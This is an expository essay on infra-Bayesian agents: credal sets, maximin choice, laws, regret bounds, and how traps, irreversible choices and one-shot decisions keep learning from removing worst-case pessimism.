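# Pessimism in infra-Bayesian agents where learning is impossible: traps, irreversibility and one-shot choices

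## Worst-case choice, laws and regret

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn and act in a world too complex for it to describe in full. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who writes as Diffractor) introduced it in 2020, as part of a research programme on AI alignment, in a series of posts that opens with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every possibility a probability and picks the policy with the best average result, where a policy is a full plan of what to do after each possible history. An infra-Bayesian agent gives no probabilities to part of its uncertainty, and for that part it looks for the policy with the best worst case.

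Critics find worst-case choice far too pessimistic, since something terrible might nearly always happen. Defenders answer that the agent also learns whatever regularities the world offers, so in the long run it assumes the worst only about things that nobody in its position could know. That answer depends heavily on the agent having a long run in which to learn, but some mistakes are permanent, some choices come only once, and some consequences are never observed by the agent.

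### Sets of probabilities

Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty that an agent does not express as a single probability. Someone who guesses "about 40%" without much confidence is not in this position, because they still have a number to calculate with. The standard way to represent Knightian uncertainty is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of any two of its members, and "closed" means that it includes its boundary. The name "credal set" comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, and Peter Walley later built a general theory around such sets (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*).

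When there are only two possible outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. Kosoy used the interval from 0.3 to 0.45 in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Suppose an agent knows only that the probability of rain tomorrow lies in this interval, and it must choose between $35 for certain and a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. The ticket's expected value is between $30 and $45, depending on the probability of rain. The maximin rule selects the option with the highest worst-case expected value, so an agent following it compares $30 with $35 and takes the $35. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the same interval would use a probability of 0.375, value the ticket at $37.50 and choose it.

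The minimum here runs over expected values, not outcomes. The ticket's worst outcome pays nothing, yet the agent values the ticket at $30 and would take it over a sure $25. So a maximin agent accepts ordinary risk, but it avoids uncertainty about the probabilities, which the width of the interval measures. Suppose a second ticket pays $100 if the day stays dry. Its worst-case value is $55, because the probability of a dry day is at least 0.55. Valued separately, the two tickets come to $85, but anyone who holds both collects exactly $100 whatever the weather. The $15 difference is the width of the interval times the $100 payout, and holding both tickets hedges it away.

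*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) established the rule in economics. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms ranks options as if by their minimum expected utility over a convex set of probabilities. Unless the person is indifferent to everything, the preferences determine that set uniquely. The main departure from standard theory is a small one. Standard expected utility requires a person's ranking of two options to stay the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option is constant, meaning that it pays the same in every case. The rain tickets show why the weaker requirement is needed, because mixing with an option that isn't constant can hedge one of the two options but not the other.

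A later paper, *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, discusses maximin alongside a stricter rule from Truman Bewley, which ranks one option above another only if it does at least as well under every probability distribution in the set. Bewley's rule doesn't rank the ticket against the $35, because the ticket is better at 0.45 and worse at 0.3. Maximin always ranks the options, which is useful for an agent that has to act. But the axioms don't determine how wide the set should be, and the agent's choice can depend heavily on the width. If the interval had run from 0.36 to 0.45, the same agent would have taken the ticket.

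### A world outside the hypotheses

Kosoy and Appel arrived at credal sets through a different problem, in learning theory. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses, and each hypothesis describes the environment completely. If the true environment is among those hypotheses, the setting is called realizable, and well-known theorems guarantee that the learner's predictions come to match what it sees. Without realizability, this guarantee does not hold.

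Kosoy and Appel now recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) to newcomers. Its first part, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives an example of how badly a learner can predict when its assumption about the data is wrong. The learner assumes that a sequence of heads and tails comes from a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. It predicts by Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *h* heads in *n* flips. The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. However much data the learner has seen, it ends each run by giving a probability of roughly two thirds to the side that has just been coming up, and the next run consists entirely of the other side.

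Adding the doubling sequence to the list of hypotheses would still leave the list too short. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an exact description of the physical world would need an astronomically large number of states, and that the world's computational complexity is far beyond that of any agent inside it. Other agents can also fall outside the hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class *H*. The strategy that does well against everything in *H* may itself fall outside *H*. If it does, at least one of the players faces an opponent that none of their hypotheses describes. Kosoy said on AXRP that Bayesian agents hold a false "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple.

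### Laws and Murphy

Kosoy's solution was to let hypotheses be incomplete. From here on, a "law" means a constraint on what the environment may do that leaves everything else open. For example, an endless sequence of bits might obey the law "every even-numbered bit is 0". As a credal set, this law is the set of all probability distributions that make the even-numbered bits 0 with certainty. The odd-numbered bits can follow any pattern, including one that no computer could work out, or no pattern.

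Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked why an agent can't put a probability distribution over that set and remain a Bayesian. Kosoy answered that averaging over the set would again commit the agent to definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits. The agent must also be able to compute the average, which brings back the assumption that the world is simple.

For an agent that acts as well as watches, Kosoy and Pathak treat a law *h* as a rule that attaches a credal set *h*(*x*) to each action *x*. In each round the agent acts, the environment settles on any distribution from that set, and the agent sees an outcome *y* and collects a reward *r*(*x*, *y*). The environment can choose differently every round and can react to everything that has happened so far. What an action is worth under the law, and what the law itself is worth, are then

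*v*(*x*) = the minimum, over all *P* in *h*(*x*), of the expected reward under *P*

*V* = the maximum of *v*(*x*) over all actions *x*

The second number is the maximin value of the law, the most that any policy can guarantee per round if the law holds. The same definition applies to longer plans, with policies in place of single actions and whole histories in place of outcomes.

Murphy is the nickname for an imagined adversary who always picks the worst environment that the law allows. The name is shorthand for the minimum in the formula and doesn't imply that the world is hostile. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a self-driving car. Physics and common driving habits determine much of what other cars will do, but the quirks of individual drivers can be described only by a set of probability distributions. The car plans against the worst distribution in that set.

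Suppose the agent guesses each bit and earns 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. It can also toss a coin whose result Murphy cannot foresee when fixing the sequence. Under the law about even bits, the agent can get every even bit right, and by tossing the coin for the odd bits it can get half of those right on average. No policy can guarantee more, so the value of the law is 0.75.

An agent normally holds many laws at once, with a prior over them, and this is where people most often misread the theory. Between laws, the agent averages. It resorts to the worst case only inside each law. With weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, the score of a policy is

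*w*₁ × (its worst case under law 1) + *w*₂ × (its worst case under law 2) + …

The discussion below the post by Diffractor and Vanessa has a good test case. An agent gives 95% probability to a law under which life goes on as usual, and 5% to a law under which anything may happen, including a meteor strike. For illustration, let a day's work be worth 1 on a normal day and 0 if the meteor comes, and let a day of saying goodbye be worth 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. When each law's worst case is weighted by its probability, work scores 0.95 and goodbyes score 0.195, so the agent goes to work. If the agent instead has a single law that permits both the normal day and the meteor, it compares the worst cases, 0 for work and 0.1 for goodbyes, and says goodbye every day. Its choice therefore depends on whether the meteor belongs to a separate law with a low probability or to the same law as the normal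 day. A law under which every policy has the same worst case adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the choice.

Mathematically, a mixture of laws is still a single credal set, as Kosoy explained on AXRP. It contains every distribution you can get by taking one distribution from each law and averaging them by the prior weights. This set is generally much smaller than the set you would get by pooling the laws, because the weights limit how much any one law's worst case can contribute to the average.

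### Regret and learnability

A policy's regret is how far it falls short of a stated benchmark. In an ordinary environment, one with fixed probabilities, the benchmark is the best that an agent could do if it knew the environment from the start. Gelb's second instalment, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, gives the example of a hungry bird facing three levers, each of which releases seeds with its own fixed probability. The benchmark is to step on the best lever every time, as a bird that knew the probabilities would. A bird that doesn't know them has to spend some steps on worse levers to find out, and its regret is the expected number of seeds it loses by doing so.

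To compare whole lives one needs a way of adding up rewards. One option is to fix a horizon, the number of rounds *T*. The other is an endless life with a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which shrinks the weight of each round relative to the one before:

total = (1 − *γ*) × (*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …)

The factor in front makes the total a weighted average of the rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1 if every reward does. The first *n* rounds carry a share 1 − *γ*ⁿ of the weight. At *γ* = 0.99, the first thousand rounds carry nearly all the weight. At *γ* = 0.999999, they carry about a tenth of one percent, so the agent can spend them all on experiments and barely lower its average. A long horizon has the same effect, since a thousand wasted rounds are half of a two-thousand-round horizon but only a millionth of a billion-round one. In both cases, the loss stays small provided that the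 wasted rounds do no lasting damage.

A class of environments is learnable if one family of policies, with a policy for each value of *γ*, has average regret that goes to zero in every member of the class as *γ* approaches 1 (or, with a fixed horizon, as *T* grows). The same family has to work for every member because the agent doesn't know which one it is in. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, sketches why problems like the bird's are always learnable. The agent plays whichever action has the best average result so far and tries the others more and more rarely. By the law of large numbers, these averages approach the actions' true expected values, so the agent's average regret goes to zero. A class may not be learnable if it contains traps, which are actions or states whose harm cannot be undone however long the agent lives.

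Gelb explains that if a countable class of environments is learnable, and a Bayesian agent gives every member positive probability, then the policies that are best under the agent's prior will learn the class. The exact probabilities stop mattering in the long run. An analogous result holds for laws.

For laws, the benchmark is humbler. Kosoy and Pathak define regret over *T* rounds as

*R* = *T* × *V* − the expected total reward

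where *V* is the maximin value of the true law. The learner competes with an agent that knew the law all along but had no idea what the environment would do within it. Appel and Kosoy have a practical reason for not asking more. If one measures regret against the best action in hindsight, as is usual in work on adversarial environments, there are families of problems where the unavoidable regret grows exponentially with the horizon. A class of laws is learnable if one family of policies has average regret going to zero under every law in the class, whatever the environment does within that law. Some broad classes pass, including a linear one for which Kosoy and Pathak prove that total regret grows only about as fast as √*T*.

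Several laws can be true at the same time, which matters for the charge of pessimism. In the bit example, if the odd bits alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, the law about even bits is true and worth 0.75, and a second law that also specifies the alternation is true and worth 1. An agent whose class contains only the first law can score 0.75 forever with no regret, although it could score 1. If a learnable class contains both laws, low regret under the second forces the score up towards 1. More generally, Appel and Kosoy state that an agent with low regret on its whole class earns, on average, at least about as much as the highest maximin value among the laws in that class that its environment obeys.

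### Sticking to the plan

The obvious way to update a credal set on new evidence is to condition each distribution in it separately, but this can turn the agent against its own plan. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with a fair coin. The agent sees the coin land and then calls "heads" or "tails". In one environment, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails, and when the coin shows heads it earns 1 for calling tails and 0 for calling heads. Always calling tails has expected values of 0.5 and 0.75 in the two environments, while matching the coin has 1 and 0.25, so maximin recommends always calling tails. But if the coin shows heads and the agent conditions each distribution separately, either call earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent is indifferent between them.

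The infra-Bayesian update repairs this by carrying forward the value of the branch that the evidence has ruled out and tracking how probable each environment had made the evidence. Had the coin shown tails, the plan would have contributed 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Adding those amounts to what each call can still earn restores the original figures and the original choice. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which implements the theory in software, stores the carried value as an "offset term" next to the probabilities. An infra-Bayesian agent in effect chooses its whole policy at the start, based on its prior, and its later updates carry out that choice.

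### Residual pessimism

Much of the caution in these examples would fade with experience. An agent that watched the weather for years might learn a law with a narrower interval for rain and begin to buy tickets. Residual pessimism is the worst-case caution that no amount of experience would remove. Sometimes it does no harm. If the odd bits really have no pattern, the agent will toss its coin over them forever, and no agent could do better without knowing the bits themselves. Residual pessimism can do harm when there is a fact to learn and the agent has no acceptable way to learn it. For example, if an agent refuses to press a harmless button because under one of its laws the button might ruin everything permanently, it will never get evidence that the button is harmless, however long it lives.

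## The reply that learning removes needless pessimism

In the comments on Kosoy and Appel's 2020 introduction, one reader asked them to defend worst-case reasoning a little more. The reader pointed out that the worst case can be arbitrarily far from the average case and that people don't plan around it. A person's worst case might be a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody chooses a policy by how well it does in that event. The reader added that if the agent's hypotheses leave out some possible worlds, the agent can't be sure of the true worst case or the true average. The reader thought worst-case reasoning simplifies this problem but doesn't remove it.

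Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many laws and takes the worst case only within each law. One of those laws can cap the probability of a stroke. If the cap for today is one in ten thousand, Murphy can take away at most a ten-thousandth of the value of a day's work, and an agent that has learned this law goes to work. The agent would have to learn the law from other people's strokes, since it could not learn from its own fatal one. Kosoy summarized infra-Bayesianism as assuming the worst only of what is "not only unknown but unknowable", and compared this to logic. The agent treats its laws as axioms and imagines the worst world in which they are true, so it secures every gain it can prove.

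For worlds outside the hypotheses, Kosoy answers that the universe only has to have some simple properties that take little computation and are worth exploiting, so the agent doesn't need a complete description of its environment.

Another commenter imagined a particle physics experiment in which the agent doesn't understand the particle and someone processes the data on an insecure computer. Assuming the worst about the data, the agent decides that the computer might now be running a hostile superintelligence and blows up the laboratory. Kosoy objected that an agent with a prior over laws doesn't start with complete Knightian uncertainty about everything and then narrow it. Its Knightian uncertainty may grow or shrink with evidence. That correction is fair, but it keeps the agent from blowing up the laboratory only if some law with substantial weight makes a hostile superintelligence on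 the computer unlikely.

### What the reply assumes

Written out in full, the reply is an argument with four premises.

1. A useful law holds in the agent's environment, and the agent's class contains that law with a prior weight that isn't tiny.
2. Under every law in the class, the agent can recover from its mistakes.
3. The agent plays many rounds.
4. The agent can compute its reward from what it observes.

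If all of this is true, a good learner's average reward rises to at least about the maximin value of the useful law. Any remaining caution then concerns only what the law leaves open.

The word "useful" is needed because "anything may happen" is a true law in every world, and knowing it doesn't help the agent. A law is useful to the extent that its maximin value exceeds what the agent could guarantee without it.

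Prior weight matters because of a simple inequality, which Matolcsi uses in a proof in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. Take the average of a policy's regret over all the laws, weighted by the prior. The regret under a law is never negative, so no single law can contribute more than the whole average. For a law with weight *w*, this gives

regret under the law ≤ (average regret over the prior) / *w*

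Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average regret is 0.001. Under a law with a weight of 0.01, the agent's regret is at most 0.1 per round. Under a law with a weight of 0.0001, the bound is 10, which is useless because regret per round can't exceed 1. More rounds can lower the average regret enough to make the second bound useful too, but a lower weight requires more rounds.

The premise about mistakes covers every law in the class, including the false ones, because learnability requires one family of policies to succeed under all of them. If the opening move that leads to heaven under one law leads to hell under another, no policy can do well under both. Matolcsi reports a theorem of Kosoy's that a class of laws with finitely many states is learnable if the laws are "communicating", meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does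 within the law.

### From bandits to episodes

The regret bounds behind the reply were first developed for a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit. Like the hungry bird with its levers, the agent picks an action, or "arm", in every round, and its choice doesn't affect which arms it will have later. The standard theory has two versions. In the stochastic version, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards. In the adversarial version, rewards can change from round to round, but if there are infinitely many arms, the reward must depend on the arm in some regular way.

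*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) replaces both assumptions with a weaker one, that the credal set of possible outcomes depends on the arm in a regular way. In one example, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. The residents of one neighbourhood make a constant number of leisure trips on average, but how the trips divide between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. The law fixes the average total and leaves the division to Murphy. Kosoy's algorithm extends UCB, a standard method in which the agent is optimistic about anything it hasn't learned yet. The agent does well if the optimism is right and learns something if it's wrong. In the extended version, the agent is optimistic about which law holds and assumes the worst only within that law. Over *N* days, its total regret grows roughly as √*N*.

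Kosoy is open about the price, which is a "weaker notion of regret" that compares the agent with the maximin value instead of the best fixed arm. The thesis also expressed the hope that later work would cover problems in which a state carries over from one step to the next. A year later, Appel and Kosoy did this for learning in episodes. They define the regret of a policy *π* under a law *h* over *T* rounds as

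*R*(*π*, *h*, *T*) = the maximum, over all environments that obey *h*, of (*T* × *V*(*h*) − the expected total reward of *π*)

where *V*(*h*) is the maximin value of *h*. They call a class learnable if some algorithm keeps this quantity below a constant times *T*ᵖ, for some *p* less than 1, under every law in the class. This is somewhat stricter than asking for average regret to go to zero, since it also demands a rate. With *p* = 1/2, the average regret falls by a factor of ten when the number of rounds grows by a factor of a hundred.

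The promise that the agent earns about as much as the best true law allows follows from rearranging the definition: in any environment that obeys *h*, the average reward is at least *V*(*h*) − *R*/*T*. An environment usually obeys several laws in the class, and the inequality holds for each of them, so it holds for the one with the highest maximin value even if the agent never finds out which law that is.

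Appel and Kosoy's algorithm achieves this without knowing the law by using an imaginary prediction market, whose odds serve as the agent's forecasts. Each law has a bettor with some starting wealth, who makes money if the law is true and the forecasts stray from what it allows. One extra bettor, a pessimist, makes money when the forecasts are higher than the actual rewards. The odds keep the bettors' total wealth the same whatever happens. A bettor who profited reliably would eventually own more than all the money in the market, which is impossible, so in the long run the forecasts must respect every true law.

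The pessimist is necessary because a forecast can be consistent with a true law and still be too optimistic. If an arm's reward is at least 0.7 under the law and is actually 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 never conflicts with the law. Given the forecasts, the agent picks actions that either have low regret under all the laws that roughly agree with the forecasts or teach it something that distinguishes those laws.

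In the episodic version, the environment has *S* states and the agent has *A* actions. Each law attaches to every state and action a credal set over the next state and the reward. An episode lasts *H* steps, and the next one begins again from the same initial state. If the laws also meet a condition on the size of rewards (in at least one environment that the law allows, no policy can expect more than 1 from any point in an episode onwards), then over *T* episodes some algorithm has a total regret of at most about

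*H* × √(*S*³*AT*)

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as *T* to the power 2/3. Even so, "many rounds" can mean a great many. With ten steps, five states and two actions, the expression comes to about 158 × √*T*, or 158/√*T* per episode. After 10,000 episodes this is 1.58, too large to be of any use on this scale of rewards. After a million it is 0.16, and after a hundred million 0.016. Real learning may go faster than an upper bound, but the algorithm is also too slow to run on large problems, and Appel and Kosoy left open whether a fast one with similar regret exists.

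Both settings assume that mistakes are recoverable. Any damage the agent does in one episode is undone before the next. Another of Kosoy's examples, in the bandit setting, shows how much knowledge the algorithm then needs from someone else. A doctor chooses a patient's drug doses every month and observes three symptoms, one of which is too poorly understood to predict. The reward takes into account the symptoms, the cost of the drugs and their long-term risks. It has to be a known function of the month's doses and symptoms, so the doctor must know the long-term risks beforehand. If a drug slowly damages the liver and the reward function doesn't include that damage, the algorithm can reach zero regret and still keep prescribing the drug.

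### A benchmark that is itself a worst case

The bounds compare the agent only with the maximin value, so they don't guarantee that it will do well by any other standard. Kosoy accepts this for the traffic lights, assuming that the city will be content with the best fixed timing for the worst conditions.

An example in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* shows how large the difference can be. An agent repeatedly picks one of two arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. Before every round, an unknown mechanism chooses each arm's probability of giving 1. The agent knows only that this probability is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent pulls arm 2 every time, even if arm 1 keeps giving more reward. The paper describes this as correct behaviour, because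 the mechanism might be an adversary that makes arm 1 look attractive and then cuts its rewards as soon as the agent switches.

Suppose, though, that arm 1 pays with probability 0.7 in every round and arm 2 with probability 0.4. Over 10,000 rounds the agent collects about 4,000 when it could have had about 7,000. Its regret is still zero, because 0.4 per round is the most that anyone could guarantee from the ranges alone. More experience won't help, because the agent has only one law and knew it from the start.

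Whether the agent can do better depends on what other hypotheses are in its class. In the comments on the 2020 introduction, Appel contrasted a hypothesis in which Murphy picks a coin's bias once, at the beginning, with one in which Murphy picks a new bias for every flip. Past flips help predict future ones only if the bias is fixed, and in that case a learner who predicts by Laplace's rule soon does well.

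So give the agent a second law, under which arm 1 always pays with a probability of 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability of 0.4. Let *w* be the prior weight of this new law, and let the old interval law have the rest. Consider the following plan for 10,000 rounds. The agent pulls arm 1 until its winnings fall 10 behind what 0.4 per pull would have brought, and if that happens, it pulls arm 2 from then on. Under the interval law, this guarantees only about 10 less than always pulling arm 2, however Murphy times the payments. Under the new law, the agent will almost certainly never turn back, and it gains about 3,000. The plan beats staying with arm 2 if

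*w* × 3,000 > (1 − *w*) × 10

which means that a weight of about a third of one percent is enough. With a single round to play, arm 1 would score 0.7*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) against 0.4 for arm 2, and *w* would have to be above 25%.

The agent in the original example is therefore stubborn because it has only one law. The extra law needn't fix the probabilities exactly. A law under which arm 1 never drops below 0.6 would also work. But the class has to contain such a law, and the law has to be true. If arm 1 sometimes collapses without warning, an agent with only these laws may have no better guarantee than 0.4.

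### Good luck that no law explains

Things can also go well in ways that no law in the class describes. Matolcsi found that the guarantees can then fail to rule out plainly foolish behaviour. Suppose that in each round the agent sees a 0 or a 1, and every 1 gives it a loss of 10. It also chooses between action X, which adds no loss, and action Y, which adds a loss of 1. Its actions have no effect on the bits, so it should always play X. The agent's laws are all bandit laws, which give a range for the probability of a 1 under each action. Now consider a policy that plays Y as long as the bits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and plays X forever after the first deviation.

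This policy has low regret under every law in the class. If a law keeps the probability of a 1 below 0.99, a long alternating sequence is extremely unlikely, so the policy soon switches to X. If a law lets Murphy produce 1s more freely than that, Murphy does more harm with a steady stream of 1s than by alternating. The agent loses nearly 10 per round to steady 1s, but only 5 per round on average to alternating bits, plus 1 for the foolish action. The foolish action therefore never occurs in the worst case and doesn't count as regret, even though an agent whose bits do alternate forever will keep choosing Y and losing the extra 1.

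A law doesn't have to explain all of the good luck to prevent this. Matolcsi's next sequence has a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1) and a 0 everywhere else. Suppose the agent has a law that puts a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and leaves the others open. If Murphy puts 1s in all the open positions, two thirds of the sequence is 1s and the agent loses 6.67 per round. The square-free sequence has slightly fewer 1s, about 61%, so the agent loses 6.08. But if the agent has a habit of playing Y when it sees that sequence, its total loss is 7.08, so Murphy would exploit the habit. The habit then causes real regret, and an agent with low regret can't have it. In general, the laws must explain enough of the good luck that the unexplained part is smaller than the loss from the mistake.

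Matolcsi also illustrates this with a hot stove. An agent has learned that the stove always burns its hand. It's raining and the agent has just stubbed its toe, which fits its picture of a world run by an evil deity. Then the rain stops, and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. Together, the sunshine and the coin are worth more than an unburnt hand, so the deity can't have sent them just to lure the agent to the stove. None of the agent's laws covers a situation this good, so its guarantee no longer gives it a reason to keep away, and it may as well celebrate by touching the stove.

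Matolcsi couldn't find a way to formulate the obvious repair, a law under which the stove always burns and everything else causes an average loss of at most *c*, with versions for many values of *c*. The average has to be taken over some period. If the law requires at least 35 good observations in every 100 turns, a world in which good and bad spells keep getting longer will eventually violate it. If the average is taken over the agent's whole life, the law must depend on the discount factor *γ*, and that can destroy learnability. In Matolcsi's example, the stove burns the agent 1/(2(1 − *γ*)) times and turns things to gold after that. An agent with discount factor *γ* has an effective lifespan of about 1/(1 − *γ*) turns, so testing this law would take half its life, however long that was. A law with a fixed 10,000 burns would be testable, because 10,000 burns are a small part of a sufficiently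 long life.

Kosoy objected in the comments that the agent in the story is exploring when it touches the stove, and that no agent can learn without exploring. Early chemists may have looked just as foolish to their neighbours. Kosoy also thought there is probably a prior that covers most good luck and is still simple enough to compute with, since simple methods such as deep learning do well in so many different areas.

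Matolcsi wasn't persuaded about the exploring. The agent has burned its hand many times, and Matolcsi found it strange that it should lose the guarantee of staying away from the stove when the weather changes. Kosoy conceded that a regret bound doesn't by itself rule out touching the stove, but added that a natural algorithm like UCB would touch it only if that were the best choice under some plausible law.

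Kosoy then looked for a stricter requirement that would exclude it, and suggested that policies should have to remain optimal when a little noise disturbs the environment. Kosoy soon withdrew this suggestion, because two laws can both be true, one more detailed than the other, and there may be no single policy that is optimal for both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich prior may have to touch the stove now and then, because there is always some possible way in which touching it does good.

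Matolcsi is right on the narrow point, since the theorem allows the foolish policy. Kosoy's defence is about which algorithms people would actually build, which is a reasonable concern. But the defence of exploration works only when the agent can recover from the harm that exploring causes.

### Learnability as an argument for maximin

Kosoy has also tried to use learnability as a reason for choosing maximin. The argument covers a wide range of decision rules for scoring a policy under a law. The policy and the law together determine a credal set of what might happen in a short stretch of the agent's life, starting at a random time. A decision rule is any continuous function that turns this set into a number, and the agent picks the policy with the highest number. Under maximin, the number is the lowest expected reward in the set. A class of laws is learnable with respect to a rule if, as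 *γ* approaches 1, one family of policies comes arbitrarily close to the best possible score under every law in the class.

Many rules fail this test even on well-behaved classes. Maximin passes on the class of all communicating laws with finitely many observable states, but learnability fails in general if the rule adds the separate worst cases for two different rewards. Kosoy lists two other kinds of rule that pass. The first is a weighted average of the best and worst cases, which Kosoy calls "mesomism". The second never gives a larger credal set a lower score, so the agent in effect treats nature as a partner. Kosoy finds this second kind uninteresting.

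Whether any other continuous rule passes is an open problem. If none does, Kosoy would count that as a new kind of justification for maximin, because as far as Kosoy knows, the classic axiomatic arguments about rational choice leave out whether an agent could learn.

Even then, learnability wouldn't decide between maximin and mesomism. Kosoy's argument for maximin here relies on guarantees. When the true environment obeys a law in a learnable class, a maximin agent eventually earns at least the law's maximin value, and best-case reasoning offers nothing comparable. In the rain ticket example from the first section, an agent that gives equal weight to the best and worst cases values the ticket at $37.50 and prefers it to a sure $35, although the ticket may be worth only $30. Someone who doesn't insist on a guarantee could reasonably make the same choice. Where no rule allows an agent to learn,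 learnability gives no reason to prefer one rule over another, so maximin needs another defence in these cases, where its caution never fades.

### Which premise fails

Traps and other irreversible choices break the premise that the agent can recover from its mistakes. An untested hypothesis can break it too, as with the harmless button that the agent never risks pressing. A one-time decision breaks the premise that there are many rounds. If the agent never sees the consequences of an action, it can't compute its reward from what it observes. The stove story lacks a useful law that accounts for the good luck.

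## Traps and the failure of regret guarantees

Suppose an agent has a job that is worth 0.5 a day and a button that it can press only once. In world G, pressing the button makes every later day worth 1. In world B, pressing it makes every later day worth 0, and nothing the agent does afterwards can change that. Working days look the same in both worlds, so the agent can't find out which one it is in without pressing the button.

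In world B, the button leads into a trap. In *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb defines a trap as a state that keeps average regret away from zero even as *γ* approaches 1. If the agent presses the button on its first day, it earns 0.5 less per day than an agent that keeps working. A longer life doesn't reduce this daily loss, because each added day in the trap is worth 0.

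If the button in world B only puts the agent out of action for 1,000 days, an agent that presses it on the first day loses 500 in total. That is 0.05 per day over a life of 10,000 days and 0.0005 per day over a life of a million days. The loss is large but recoverable. An agent with a long enough life should press the button straight away, since the average daily loss in the bad world becomes negligible and the gain in the good world lasts for life.

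The definition depends only on the limit, so even a setback of ten thousand years would count as recoverable. Kosoy calls damaging but reversible mistakes "quasi-traps" because they resemble traps on shorter timescales.

Matolcsi, in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, remarks that the real world is full of traps, most notably death. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy adds that traps are an especially acute problem when other agents are around, because they have memories. For instance, a shop that cheats a customer may never regain that customer's trust.

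### No policy does well in both worlds

Let *q* be the share of its life that the agent expects to spend after pressing the button. An agent that presses on the first day has *q* = 1, and one that never presses has *q* = 0. An agent that presses halfway through its life, or tosses a coin on the first day to decide between pressing at once and never pressing, has *q* = 0.5. (If the agent discounts the future, each day counts according to its weight.) Its average reward per day is

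0.5 + 0.5*q* in world G

0.5 − 0.5*q* in world B

The best possible averages are 1 in world G and 0.5 in world B, so its regret per day is

0.5 × (1 − *q*) in world G

0.5 × *q* in world B

The two regrets always add up to 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. The agent minimizes the larger regret by choosing *q* = 0.5, which makes both 0.25. This holds however long the agent lives, so no family of policies can bring both regrets to zero as life gets longer. The class made up of G and B is therefore not learnable.

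Gelb uses a starker example from the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, in which no option is safe. In the first world, an agent that starts by moving left goes to heaven and loses nothing from then on. If it moves right, it goes to hell and loses 1 on every step. The second world swaps heaven and hell. A policy's regrets in the two worlds add up to 1, so its worst-case regret is at least 0.5. If the agent gives the first world a probability of 0.4 and the second 0.6, its best policy is to go right, with a 40% chance of eternal hell.

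### Getting back from anywhere

Most of learning theory rules out traps by assumption. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. An MDP is communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other, as it can under the laws in Kosoy's theorem. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) explains this as the assumption that an agent can always recover from one wrong action.

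The diameter *D* of an MDP measures how long recovery can take. It is the expected number of steps on the fastest route from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. An MDP is communicating if its diameter is finite.

The condition makes learning possible because it puts a limit on the price of an experiment. The agent can travel to any state, try an action there and travel on, and each trip takes about *D* steps at most. The number of trials it needs grows much more slowly than its lifetime, so experiments take up a smaller and smaller share of its life. *REGAL* (2012) cites an algorithm by Auer and colleagues whose total regret after *T* steps, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, is at most about

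*D* × *S* × √(*AT*)

where *S* is the number of states and *A* the number of actions. With five states, two actions and a diameter of 10, this comes to about 0.07 per step after a million steps. With a diameter of 1,000, the agent needs ten billion steps to reach the same figure. If there is no way back at all, the diameter is infinite and the bound says nothing.

Newer results still depend on this condition. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) shows that a certain lower bound on regret is finite in every communicating model, but the paper's simple estimate of that bound grows with the cube of the model's diameter.

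A slightly weaker condition is that the MDP is weakly communicating. According to *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024), this means the agent can travel between all its states except some that it will leave for good whatever it does. *REGAL* extends the regret bound to such MDPs and replaces the diameter with a smaller quantity, which measures how much total reward the agent can lose by starting in a bad state. A long detour then matters less if the rewards along the way are nearly as good. The button problem meets neither condition, because the agent can stay at its job forever but can't return to it after pressing the button.

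Some classes with traps are still learnable. If a lamp beside the button were green in world G and red in world B, the agent could look at the lamp and then do the right thing in either world. Kosoy thinks that humans often deal with irreversible choices by studying them safely first. But even checking whether a given prior allows this is computationally hard.

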